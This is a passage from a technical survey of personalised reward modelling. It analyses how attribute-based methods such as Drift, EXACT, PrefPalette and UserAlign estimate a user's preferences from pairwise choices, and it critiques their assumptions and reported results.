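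The sum also assumes that each attribute adds the same amount whatever the others are. Decision theory has an exact test for this that uses gambles. Suppose a coin toss gives Ana either a response that is both concise and direct or one that is neither. A second coin toss gives her either a response that is only concise or one that is only direct. Both gambles offer a 50% chance of concision and a 50% chance of directness, so if her preferences are additive she must be indifferent between them. If she mainly wants the assistant to get to the point, and either quality achieves that, she will choose the second gamble.

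Suppose Ana's reward is 0 for a response that is neither concise nor direct, 1 for a response with one of these qualities, and 1.2 for a response with both. The least-squares fit of a sum to these four cases adds 0.6 for each quality. It predicts a 65% chance that Ana will pick a concise response over one with neither quality, but the true chance is 73%. It also predicts a 65% chance that she will pick a response with both qualities over one that is only direct, but the true chance is 55%.

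Overlap causes a separate problem when two attributes' scores rise and fall together. If every response in Ana's feedback scores the same on "concise" as on "direct", then weights of (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.4) all predict the same choices. The profile is readable, but the split of weight between the two attributes is as arbitrary as the sign of an entry in an embedding.

Finally, a name has to mean the same thing to the user, the designer and the model. Yu and colleagues write that "Direct" and "Concise" both encourage brevity, but Drift's instruction for "Direct" is to use "a firm and directive tone", which a long response could also do. Drift also uses "Social" for expertise in sociology and "Flexible" for valuing flexibility over strict adherence to principles. A user who saw a high weight on "Social" would probably think that the system had found them chatty. EXACT adds only the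 names to the prompt, after the label "Attributes:", and leaves the model to interpret them. The two systems use the same names, but a name may not have the same meaning in both.

### Subsets, signed weights and target levels

The simplest profile is an unordered subset of the vocabulary, like the three words that EXACT stores for each past prompt. It is easy to read and can go into a prompt unchanged. Choosing three words from 42 allows 11,480 combinations, but none can record how much a user likes something, which of the three words matters most, or what the user dislikes. If "sycophant" is absent from the subset, the user might dislike that trait or not care about it.

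Dropping the weights may do less harm than one would expect. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes discusses using several numerical measures to predict outcomes such as a graduate student's grades, and presents evidence that linear models beat clinical intuition at this even when their weights aren't optimal. Dawes calls equal weighting "quite robust" for this purpose. The finding applies only in part here, because an equal-weight formula still adds up separate scores, while EXACT puts all its chosen words into one prompt and measures their joint effect. If "Direct" contributes nothing once "Concise" is in the prompt, the joint score reflects this. EXACT therefore doesn't need to assume, as a weighted sum does, that the effects of separate attributes add up.

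Signed weights, as in Drift, can record how strongly a user likes or dislikes an attribute. But more of a positively weighted attribute always raises the score. If "concise" has a positive weight and nothing counters it, the highest-scoring response is the shortest one possible, as with P-RLHF's empty summaries.

A profile of target levels avoids this by storing how much of each attribute the user wants. If $t_a$ is the target and $w_a \ge 0$ says how much a miss matters, the reward is

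$$r(y)=-\sum_a w_a\big(s_a(y)-t_a\big)^2.$$

Suppose Ana wants a formality of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a weight of 0.5. A response at level 2 gets −0.5 and one at level 5 gets −2.0, so she picks the first 82% of the time. No signed weight on formality can represent her taste, because a positive weight ranks level 5 above level 3 and a negative weight ranks level 1 above it. This is PAL's ideal point with a name on every axis. Multiplying out the square gives

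$$-w_a(s_a-t_a)^2=2w_at_a\,s_a-w_a\,s_a^2-w_at_a^2,$$

and the last term cancels when we compare two responses. A target is therefore the same as a weighted sum in which each attribute appears twice, once as its score and once as its square. The cost is two numbers to estimate for each attribute instead of one, and scores that mean the same level on every prompt.

### Scoring by prompt difference

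All three forms need some way to tell how concise or formal a response is. Drift and EXACT use the log-ratio reward, comparing a finished response's log-probability with and without the attribute in the prompt. A language model gives a probability for every next word, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, including the point where it ends. For the response "Freeze the wax", with invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

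| | Freeze | the | wax | end of response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability with the plain instruction | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability with "concise" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Difference in log-probability | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |

The whole response has a log-probability of −7.4 with the plain instruction and −5.4 with the "concise" one, so its score is about 2.0. Most of this comes from stopping after three words, which is five times as likely with the "concise" instruction. Suppose the same change of instruction lowers the log-probability of a friendly, three-paragraph response from −210.0 to −211.5, giving it a score of −1.5. The two scores differ by 3.5. If Ana's weight on "concise" is 0.8 and we ignore everything else, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that she picks the short response 94% of the time.

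Adding an attribute only takes one more sentence, and the method uses fairly little compute. Scoring both responses in 20 pairs with 41 attributes and the plain instruction takes 1,680 passes through a model, and Drift uses small models of one or two billion parameters.

The scores are not on a common scale, however. An instruction to use internet slang changes a model's writing a great deal and can produce much larger scores than an instruction to be modest, so two attributes with the same weight can have very different influence. Longer responses can also get larger scores, because the score adds up the differences without dividing by the number of words. If an instruction makes each word of a 200-word response 1% less probable, the total is −2.0, as large as the effect in the table.

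Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail to capture some attributes accurately, but argue that this does little harm because the system is unlikely to use an unreliable attribute when it writes. That is a fair answer if the score is mostly noise, because noise won't predict the user's choices and the weight will tend to be small. But it doesn't address a score that reliably measures the wrong thing. If the instruction about sociology happens to favour long responses, a user who likes long responses will get a large weight on "Social". The system will predict their choices well, but their preference for length will be labelled "Social" in the profile.

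### Scoring by a trained predictor

The alternative is to train a model to recognise each attribute. Ordinary texts are poor training material because formal texts also tend to be longer and more polite, so a model meant to recognise formality could learn length or politeness instead. Li, Sclar and colleagues (*PrefPalette*, 2025) therefore had Llama 3 405B rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of one attribute, keeping everything else the same. They took 100 comments from each of 680 communities, which gives 340,000 rewrites for each attribute. Five versions of a comment form ten pairs, so there are 680,000 pairs in which one text has more of the attribute than the other.

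They then trained a one-billion-parameter model for each attribute to score the higher-level version in each pair above the other. They used the reward-model loss, with the version that has more of the attribute in place of the preferred response.

On rewrites held back from training, the predictors ordered each pair correctly at least 98.4% of the time for every attribute. But the same large model wrote the test pairs, so the figure shows that the small models learned that large model's version of sarcasm or humour. Li and colleagues note that they did not directly validate the attributes with human annotations. Prompt difference similarly depends on how well a model interprets a word, though the 405-billion-parameter model here probably interprets words better than the small models that Drift uses.

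The rewrites may also differ in more than one attribute. The published example varies how supportive a comment about a medical symptom is. The neutral version (level 3) has 18 words and no slang. The hostile version (level 1) has 57 words and the warm version (level 5) has 49, and both use slang and capital letters for emphasis. Verbosity and formality, which are separate attributes in PrefPalette, changed along with supportiveness.

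### PrefPalette's results on Reddit

PrefPalette uses 19 attributes. Nine concern how people communicate: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are the basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

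The task is to predict which of two comments got more net votes in a Reddit community, and Li and colleagues tested it on 45 communities chosen at random. The main model reads the post and the comment and turns them into a vector $h$. For each attribute, it also receives the predictor's hidden state $h_a$, the internal vector from which the predictor computes its score. An attention mechanism, a small network that decides how much to draw on each input, combines them:

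$$h_{\text{combined}}=h+\gamma\sum_{a=1}^{19}\alpha_a h_a,\qquad \alpha_a\ge 0,\qquad \sum_a\alpha_a=1.$$

A final layer turns the combined vector into a reward. The weights $\alpha_a$ depend on the post and the comment, and their average over a community serves as that community's profile. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | What it uses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | a prompt, with no training on votes | 57.9% |
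| Dialog-RPT | training on votes | 80.9% |
| ValueScope | training on votes and time data | 83.7% |
| PrefPalette-Score | the above and 19 attribute scores, added as text | 84.0% |
| PrefPalette | the above with hidden states instead of scores | 84.9% |

Li and colleagues report that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6%. That figure is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy of 57.9%, so the gain is 27 percentage points. Training on votes accounts for 23 of those points and time data for 2.8. Named attributes add 1.2, or 0.3 if the model gets the attribute scores rather than the hidden states. Accuracy varies by 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs, so the 0.3 could be chance, but the 1.2 probably isn't.

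The gain varies between communities. In r/humor, accuracy rises from 87.3% without attributes to 91.8% with the nine communication attributes, while r/Conservative gains 0.9 points from either set. Averaged over all communities, accuracy is 84.5% with the communication attributes alone and 84.4% with the Schwartz values alone. Because two very different lists work about equally well, part of the benefit may come from processing the comment with 19 extra models, regardless of which attributes they predict. A control using hidden states from predictors trained on arbitrary properties would have helped test this.

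PrefPalette also models communities, not individuals. Net votes add up the choices of many people, so a community where half the voters love sarcasm and half hate it may look indifferent to it. Votes also reflect more than taste, as the gain from time data suggests. These results don't show that 19 attributes would describe Ana, or that the system could learn her weights from 20 pairs.

### What the attention weights mean

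Some community profiles look sensible. Verbosity and stimulation have the highest weights in r/AskHistorians, where long, researched answers are the norm, and sarcasm ranks first in r/MaliciousCompliance. Others are harder to explain. Tradition ranks first in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak, self-deprecating jokes, and empathy is among the top two in r/dataisbeautiful.

The weights are also easy to misread, because they can't be negative. A large $\alpha_a$ means that the model draws heavily on the predictor for that attribute, which is as useful for a community that hates sarcasm as for one that loves it. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe high weights as what a community values. To check this, they compared the weights with how well each attribute goes along with votes:

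| Attribute and community | Weight in PrefPalette | Correlation with votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity, r/AskHistorians | high | 0.12 |
| Stimulation, r/AskHistorians | high | 0.10 |
| Security, r/AskHistorians | low | −0.04 |
| Power, r/AskHistorians | low | −0.06 |
| Verbosity, r/HighQualityGifs | low | −0.06 |

The signs of the correlations fit the interpretation, but the correlations are very weak. Length has a correlation of 0.12 with votes, so it accounts for about 1.4% of their variation. Verbosity is a character count, while four annotators rated 100 pairs of comments for each of the other attributes. With 100 pairs, chance can easily produce correlations between about -0.2 and 0.2, so the ratings can't distinguish stimulation from security or power.

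The explanations of individual predictions are even weaker. Li and colleagues list the three most influential attributes for each of six example pairs, two from each of three communities. Both pairs from a community have the same three attributes with the same values, although PrefPalette gets one pair right and the other wrong. For r/confession, the listed attributes are stimulation, directness and hedonism, but Li and colleagues attribute the correct prediction to an emphasis on empathy and supportiveness.

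### Hidden states with a name attached

A person can read a comment and judge whether its sarcasm score is right. The score is only one summary of the sarcasm predictor's hidden state, which Li and colleagues report is a vector of 3,200 numbers. The predictor's training ensures that this vector contains information about sarcasm, but doesn't exclude information about the comment's topic, length or quality. The main model can use whatever information in the vector helps it predict votes.

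The results suggest that PrefPalette uses information beyond the attribute scores, since replacing the scores with hidden states accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 points that attributes add. However, PrefPalette-Score also receives the scores as text instead of through the attention mechanism, so some of the 0.9 points may come from that difference. Passing single scores through the same mechanism would show how much of the gain depends on the rest of the hidden-state vector.

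During training, Li and colleagues switch off PrefPalette's attribute input increasingly often, up to 80% of the time, so that the finished model can predict votes from the post and comment alone. Using the model this way avoids running 19 predictors but leaves no attention weights to inspect. Whatever the model learned from the attributes is in its ordinary parameters, where a user can't read or change it. Only the scores are readable as attributes, because the hidden states are embeddings with attribute labels attached.

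## Estimating a user's attribute weights from pairwise choices

Attribute scores describe responses, so a system must also estimate how much each attribute matters to a particular person. Drift does this by adding up the differences in attribute scores between the responses the person chose and the ones they rejected.

### Drift's weights

For each recorded pair, Drift scores both responses on 41 attributes by prompt difference. It then subtracts the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's. Suppose the vocabulary has only three attributes and Ana has judged three pairs:

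| Prompt | Concise | Formal | Humorous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wax on a tablecloth | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Cover letter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sore throat | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| **Weight** | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Let $d_j$ be the row of differences for pair $j$ and $D$ the sum of the rows. Drift looks for the weights $p$ that put the chosen responses ahead of the rejected ones by as much as possible in total:

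$$\max_p\ D^\top p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p\|=1.$$

Without the limit on length there would be no maximum, since doubling every weight would double the total. With it, the total equals $\|D\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $D$ and $p$. This is largest when the two point the same way, so

$$p=\frac{D}{\|D\|}.$$

Solving this takes only a sum and a division, although Kim and colleagues call it a quadratic program. Ana's sum is $(6,2,-2)$, and dividing it by its length, $\sqrt{44}\approx 6.63$, gives the weights in the last row.

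Suppose Ana sees a new pair in which the first response scores 1 lower than the second on conciseness, 2 higher on formality and the same on humor. The first response's relative score is $0.90\times(-1)+0.30\times 2=-0.30$, so Drift predicts that she will pick the second. After she chooses, the system can add the new row to the sum and rescale without retraining.

Because the length is fixed, the weights show how much each attribute matters relative to the others, but not whether the user has strong preferences or chooses almost at random. A user whose differences sum to $(0.3,0.1,-0.1)$ gets the same weights as Ana, although this user's choices barely favour concise responses.

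### Comparison with Bradley-Terry regression

The standard alternative is logistic regression on the differences, which finds the weights that maximise the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices. Kim and colleagues start from this problem but drop the logistic function, arguing that it always rises with the reward difference. This makes no difference for a single pair, because the same weights maximise both the probability and the reward difference, but it changes the estimated weights when there are several pairs.

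Regression improves the weights step by step, and at each step it moves them in the direction

$$\sum_j \big(1-\sigma(p^\top d_j)\big)\,d_j.$$

The factor in front of each $d_j$ is the probability the current weights assign to the wrong choice. When all the weights are zero, this factor is 1/2 for every pair, so the first step points along $D$, which is Drift's estimate. After that, pairs that the regression already predicts correctly and confidently contribute less to each step, whereas Drift counts them in full.

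The two methods make different predictions for Ana. Drift counts the sore-throat pair's large difference in concision in full. Regression soon predicts that pair well, and its weights then depend more on the cover-letter pair, where concision and formality count equally. If we limit the regression weights to length 1, as in Drift, they come to about $(0.86,0.46,-0.22)$ and give the new pair a score of +0.06, which narrowly predicts the opposite choice from Drift's. If we relax the limit, the weights grow and their direction approaches $(0.71,0.71,0)$, which clearly favours the more formal response. Three pairs are too few to tell which prediction is better.

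Kim and colleagues compared Drift with logistic regression on one PRISM user and found the regression unstable and less accurate when there were few examples. But their regression labelled each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, which treats a response as good or bad regardless of the alternative. They conclude that preferences should be treated as relative. Bradley-Terry regression already does this, so the result doesn't show that Drift's sum is better than a pairwise fit.

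### Large scores and long responses

Drift multiplies a score by a weight that is a sum of scores, so an attribute's scale affects the result twice. Suppose the instruction for "formal" changed the model's writing enough to triple every formality difference. Ana's sum would become $(6,6,-2)$ and the new pair's difference $(-1,6,0)$. Formality's contribution relative to concision's would rise ninefold, and the new pair's score would go from −0.30 to +3.44, even though Ana and the responses had not changed. Dividing each attribute's scores by their usual spread would prevent this, but Drift's published algorithm doesn't do so.

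Long responses cause a similar problem, because their scores can be several times larger than those of short ones. Suppose Ana asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister and picks the longer response, with a difference of $(-8,3,2)$. The sum becomes $(-2,5,0)$ and the weights become about $(-0.37,0.93,0)$. This one choice changes the estimated weight on concision from positive to negative, and the weights now predict the wrong choice for the sore-throat pair.

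A designer could divide each score by the number of words, but much of the signal for "concise" comes from where a response stops, and dividing would shrink that signal most in long responses. Rescaling each pair's row to unit norm would instead give every choice the same total influence. The problem is smaller in PRISM than it would be in ordinary chat, because PRISM's responses are short.

### Overlapping attributes

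Apart from the final rescaling, Drift computes each attribute's weight from that attribute's differences alone, so it does not separate the effects of correlated attributes. Yu and colleagues note that several attributes in this vocabulary are correlated, such as "Formal" with "Respect" and "Analytic" with "Engineer" or "Code".

Suppose we add "direct" to Ana's vocabulary and its differences always equal those for "concise". Before rescaling, brevity contributed −6 to the new pair's score and formality +4. Brevity now contributes −12 because it is counted twice, and the rescaled score moves from −0.30 to −0.89. A vocabulary with three words for brevity and one for formality therefore gives brevity more influence on the score before any user has made a choice. A Bradley-Terry regression with enough pairs would divide the weight between the duplicates and make the same predictions as it did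 without the added word.

Overlap can also reverse a sign. Imagine a user whose true reward is $1\times$ concise $+\ 0.5\times$ formal, and suppose formal responses tend to be long, so that the two differences have a correlation of −0.8 and equal spread. If $C$ is the matrix of correlations and $w$ the true weights, then for normally distributed differences Drift's weights approach the direction of

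$$Cw=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The user likes formality, but the profile records that they dislike it, because they mostly chose short responses and short responses were mostly informal. More pairs of the same kind would not correct the error, although regression on those pairs would recover the true weights. The wrong weights rank 79% of such pairs in the same order as the user's true reward, so a developer who checked only pairwise accuracy could easily miss the error. The error would do more damage when the system writes responses, because it would steer them away from formality.

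With few pairs, though, ignoring the overlap is partly an advantage. Regression with 41 attributes can usually fit 20 choices perfectly, even if they were random, because it has more weights than pairs. The weights then grow without limit unless the designer limits them. Drift is less able to fit chance patterns because each of its weights is just a sum of 20 numbers, one per pair.

But chance still affects those totals. If a user cared about none of the 41 attributes, about two would still have totals more than two standard errors from zero, and they would stand out in the profile.

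### Steering the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Drift leaves the large model unchanged and adds a correction to its logits from a small model, which it runs once with the plain instruction and once with each attribute's instruction:

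$$h_{\text{Drift}}(t)=h_{\text{large}}(t)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a\big(h_a(t)-h_0(t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is a candidate token, $h_a$ is the small model's logit under the instruction for attribute $a$, and $h_0$ is its logit under the plain instruction. The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect, and Kim and colleagues use 0.5, which doubles every weight.

Suppose both models give a 10% chance that the response ends at the current point, and the instruction to be concise raises this to 20% in the small model. The instruction multiplies the odds of stopping by 2.25. With Ana's weight of 0.90 and $\beta=0.5$, Drift multiplies the large model's odds by $2.25^{1.8}\approx 4.3$, which raises the chance of stopping to 32%, more than the 20% the instruction produced in the small model. A negative weight on humour reduces the probability of tokens that the humorous instruction favours.

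For every token, the small model runs once per attribute and once for the plain instruction. To limit this computation, Drift writes using only the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, though it scores past choices on all 41. If the compute for a run is roughly proportional to a model's size, eight runs of a one-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as one run of the eight-billion-parameter model they steer, so Drift doubles the compute needed for writing. Using all 41 attributes would raise it to about six times the original. The usual alternative, writing ten complete responses and keeping the one a small reward model scores highest, takes about eleven times the original.

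Kim and colleagues found that cutting the list from 40 attributes to 10 lowered prediction accuracy only modestly. The drop was slightly larger for real users than for simulated ones, which they take as a sign that real preferences are more complex.

Steering also raised the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, and Kim and colleagues recommend sampling only from the more probable tokens to avoid unreliable ones. The two models must use the same tokens, which usually means taking both from one model family.

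### Results on simulated and real users

Kim and colleagues tested Drift mainly on ten simulated people, based on written personas, such as a seasoned construction and engineering consultant, from an existing dataset. GPT-4 scored three answers to each question as each persona would. This produced an average of 7,645 examples per persona, enough to train a reliable reward model for each one and use it as a judge.

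Kim and colleagues then gave each method between 10 and 500 examples. Ordinary reward models with one or two billion parameters stayed below 60% pairwise accuracy with fewer than 500 examples. Drift did better with 50 examples than these models did with 500. It improved sharply up to about 100 examples and then levelled off. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on a persona's full data exceeded 85%. Drift's advantage is therefore largest when data is scarce, and they accept that conventional training may overtake it when data is plentiful.

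In the preprint's abstract, Kim and colleagues claim that Drift "significantly outperforms RLHF baselines" with 50 to 100 examples, but in the abstract of the conference version they claim only performance "comparable to standard RLHF methods".

Drift's experiments with real people used six PRISM users with more than 50 pairs each, about two and a half times the average, and trained on 10 to 40 pairs. Reward models performed close to chance, and Drift did clearly better. The best-known figure, about 70% accuracy from 50 examples, comes from a single person, user1008. If a user has only slightly more than 50 pairs, training on 50 leaves very few for testing. With ten test pairs, 70% would mean seven correct predictions. The preprint's introduction also mentions that Drift beat a reward model trained on 500 examples, but no PRISM user supplied that many, so that comparison must come from the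 simulated personas.

Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 what PRISM users had written about themselves and their preferences, and asked it to predict the users' choices. GPT-4 predicted about 57% of them correctly. The result favours learning from choices over relying on self-descriptions, although Kim and colleagues caution that the experiment did not fully test what people can say about their own tastes.

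To test the writing, they trained each method on 100 pairs per persona and compared its responses with the unmodified model's. These are the win rates for Llama-8B:

| Method | Judged by the persona's reward model | Judged by GPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model (PPO) | 48% | 45% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 53% | 52% |
| Best of ten responses | 53% | 54% |
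| DPA, a trained method given Drift's weights on HelpSteer2 attributes | 55% | 56% |
| Drift | 61% | 63% |

Drift's lead is consistent, and the results with Gemma-9B were almost the same. But the training data and both judges depend on GPT models. GPT-4 made the choices used to train the reward models that serve as one judge, and the other judge is a GPT model. The results therefore show that Drift can steer a model towards responses that GPT models would choose for a persona. For real users, the only evidence is a few example responses, which those users never saw.

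### A rerun with fewer pairs

Yu and colleagues later ran Drift as a rival to their own system, EXACT. Their simplest baseline puts the user's past choices in the prompt and lets the model work out the pattern for itself. These are the pairwise accuracies:

| Data and model | Past choices in the prompt | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| PRISM, Gemma-2-9B | 59.3% | 61.3% |
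| PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8% | 56.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| Reddit summaries, Gemma-2-9B | 63.6% | 58.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 55.6% |

Drift is ahead by one to two points in five rows and behind by more than five in the sixth. None of its figures comes near 70%. The most likely reason is that it had less data, since the randomly chosen PRISM users had about 16 training pairs each, compared with up to 50 for user1008. Yu and colleagues also had more reason to tune EXACT than Drift.

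The table's precision is also doubtful. With so few test pairs, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 8 points between samples of users, but Yu and colleagues report about half a point or less for Drift on PRISM. Such a small spread is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. A gap of one or two points between methods could easily be noise.

Drift did better at generating responses than at making predictions. On the Reddit summaries, a language model judge preferred its responses to the unmodified model's in 66% to 69% of comparisons, a higher win rate than Kim and colleagues had themselves reported.

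### One choice, many explanations

Estimation is difficult partly because a single choice reveals very little about a user's weights. When Ana picks the response about candle wax, whose attribute scores differ from the other response's by $d=(2,1,-1)$, she may want concision, formality or less humour. She may also dislike formality but like concision enough to make up for it. Every weight vector $p$ with $p^\top d>0$ is consistent with her choice, and these vectors cover exactly half of all directions. Drift estimates her weights as $(0.82,0.41,-0.41)$, which assigns her all three preferences in proportion to the differences.

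More choices help only if the attributes vary separately. Another pair with a difference of $(4,2,-2)$ would not rule out any more weights, but her choice between two responses that differ only in formality would show whether she likes formality. A system that can choose which pairs to show therefore needs fewer of them. The way PReF chooses questions to learn an embedding also suggests this.

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, developed a method called UserAlign that chooses its questions to find one good response quickly. It starts from a fixed pool of responses to the user's prompt, usually 20 texts or 40 images, and repeats these steps:

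1. It fits Bradley-Terry weights to the answers so far, with a limit on their length.
2. It takes the response that scores best under those weights.
3. Among all the weights that are still possible, it looks for the ones under which some rival would beat that response by the most.
4. It asks the user to choose between the two, unless the rival's largest possible lead is below a set threshold, in which case it stops.

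A cautious rule for deciding which weights are still possible allows for mistaken answers and comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it learns very slowly. UserAlign instead treats every answer as correct and discards all the weights that contradict it, so one careless click can permanently rule out the user's true weights. Pădurean and colleagues defend treating answers as correct in short sessions on a single task, where people usually know what they want.

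The first test of UserAlign used questions about food, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. UserAlign's final response beat the model's default answer 98.7% of the time after an average of 19 questions. Asking about 20 random pairs gave 90%, and the cautious version of UserAlign reached only 84.7% after 199 questions. But 19 questions are enough to find the best of 20 responses without modeling the user's preferences, by comparing the winner of each pair with the next response. A test with a pool of 1,000 responses is more informative. After ten questions, UserAlign won 90.7% of the time and random pairs won 76%, so UserAlign must have learned something about responses it had never shown the user.

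Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people, who answered the questions and then judged the final responses. Among those who followed their own taste, the food response UserAlign chose after ten questions beat the default 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the questions used random pairs. For images, the figures after 20 questions were 82.4% and 79.2%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so UserAlign's advantage over random pairs is likely but not certain for food and could be chance for images. Both methods did much better than picking a response from the pool at random, which beat the default about 43% of the time.

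Most of these tests used embeddings of 64 or 512 numbers as features, so people can't interpret the resulting weights. One used two named attributes, how spicy a dish is and how plant-based it is, which GPT-4o scored from −1 to 1. The same procedure would work with a longer list of named attributes, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a good profile, because UserAlign asks only for the comparisons it needs to find the best response in the pool. If the same response wins whether or not Ana likes formality, UserAlign doesn't need to determine whether she does. It also starts over with each prompt, while Drift applies a single set of weights to everything a user asks.

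## Selecting attributes for each prompt when preferences change with context

A single set of weights works only if a person wants the same qualities from every kind of answer. Ana might want two sentences about a wax stain but a long, patient reply about a quarrel with her sister. Yu and colleagues introduced the term "contextual preference shift" for this kind of change in a user's preferences from one kind of prompt to another. Their system, EXACT, responds to such shifts by choosing a few attributes for each new prompt.

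Suppose Ana's weight on "concise" is +1 for household questions and −1 for family advice, and two responses differ by 2 in their "concise" scores. She then picks the shorter one 88% of the time on household questions and 12% of the time on family advice. If three quarters of her feedback is about household questions, the best single weight is about +0.4, which predicts that she picks the shorter response 69% of the time in both contexts. That is too low for household questions, and it predicts the wrong preference for family advice. If her feedback is evenly divided, the best single weight is 0, which implies that Ana doesn't care about concision even though it strongly affects her choices in both contexts.

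### Slovic's constructed preferences

Yu and colleagues base the idea on a psychological theory from Slovic's *The construction of preference* (1995), that people often form a preference while answering a question about it instead of reporting one they already had. The main evidence is preference reversals, in which people rank the same options in opposite orders when asked in two equivalent ways.

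In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets. The first offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, and the second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the first bet set a higher selling price on the second. Slovic explains that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. In another study, people compared two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

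These reversals came from asking about the same thing in different ways, so they show that circumstances can shape a preference, but not that people want a different style of answer for each topic. Slovic applies the theory to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs and surgery. He also reports that reversals disappeared in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who ask an assistant several questions a day get plenty of repetition, so their preferences about answers may be more settled.

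The theory applies more directly to how researchers collect feedback. Slovic groups rating scales with price-setting, and people tend to give the most important attribute less weight in these tasks than when they choose directly between two options. PRISM collects ratings with a slider, so preference pairs derived from them may understate a user's main concern.

### Real shifts and noisy choices

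*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer preferences that change with context. One of its simulated users is a researcher who wants classical methods in a paper with Dr Chen and computational methods in a paper with Dr Park. The benchmark has 756 histories of eight conversations each, and a model must use each history to infer what the user wants in a ninth conversation. None of the ten models tested exceeded 50% precision, the share of inferred requirements that were right, or 65% recall, the share of the user's requirements that the model found. The results show that models handle conflicting preferences badly, but not how often real people have them, because the benchmark deliberately includes such conflicts in a third of its histories.

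An apparent change in preference can also be a mistake. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If every choice has the same independent chance $e$ of being a mistake, two judgements agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, and 68% agreement implies $e=20\%$. The true rate may be lower, because judging the two responses equally good the second time would have counted as disagreement.

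With an error rate of 20%, a person's preferences will often seem to shift even if they never change. Two choices that depend on the same attribute will conflict whenever exactly one of them is a mistake, which happens $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$ of the time. Twenty such choices form 190 pairs, so about 60 pairs will seem to show a shift. Examples of apparent shifts are therefore easy to find, but they are weak evidence that the person's preferences change with context.

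Real shifts in preference repeat, unlike mistakes. Ana might pick the longer response to seven of eight family questions but only one of eight household questions. If the subject made no difference to her choices, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A typical PRISM user has too few pairs on any one subject for this test, and Yu and colleagues compare single choices instead.

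Yu and colleagues' examples also have simpler explanations. One user preferred a lasagne answer with ingredients and numbered instructions, but for last-minute exam study preferred flowing advice to a numbered list. They interpret this as a shift from structured to flowing text. In the excerpts they print, however, the rejected lasagne answer contains no recipe, and the rejected study list has only two tips, compared with five in the preferred text. A constant preference for the more useful answer would explain both choices.

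The dataset labels on the examples also seem to be swapped. The examples marked as PRISM are summaries of Reddit posts whose titles give the poster's age and sex, while those marked as Reddit summaries are chat questions about lasagne, exams and a poem about a cat. If the labels are swapped, the person whose preferences seem to change between Reddit posts was a hired labeller whom Stiennon and colleagues had trained to apply fixed criteria.

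### How EXACT chooses and reuses attributes

EXACT goes through a user's past pairs one at a time. For each pair, it looks for the set of words $A$ that, when added to the prompt $x$, most favours the chosen response $y_w$ over the rejected one $y_l$:

$$\max_A\ \log \pi(y_w\mid x,A)-\log \pi(y_l\mid x,A).$$

Here $\pi$ is the unmodified language model. EXACT uses a greedy search, which adds one word at a time, instead of testing all 11,480 sets of three words. It tries all 42 words and keeps the best, tries the other 41 alongside it and again keeps the best, and then tries the remaining 40 alongside the first two. This takes $42+41+40=123$ evaluations per pair, and each evaluation scores both responses.

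EXACT stores the three words with the prompt. If several pairs share a prompt, it keeps only the three words with the highest score. An existing model also turns the prompt into a vector that reflects its meaning. This vector represents the prompt rather than the user, whose profile remains a readable list of past prompts with three words each.

Suppose Ana now asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. EXACT computes a vector for the new prompt and finds the past prompt whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it, probably the one about candle wax. It adds the words stored with that past prompt, say "Concise", "Direct" and "Easy", to the new prompt, and the model writes its answer. To predict which of two existing responses Ana would choose, EXACT compares their log-ratio rewards given the same three words.

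When Ana makes another choice, EXACT adds one more prompt and its words to the list, without training anything. Yu and colleagues report that computing the vector and searching the list take about 5% of the total time to produce a response. EXACT also needs only one language model, while Drift needs two.

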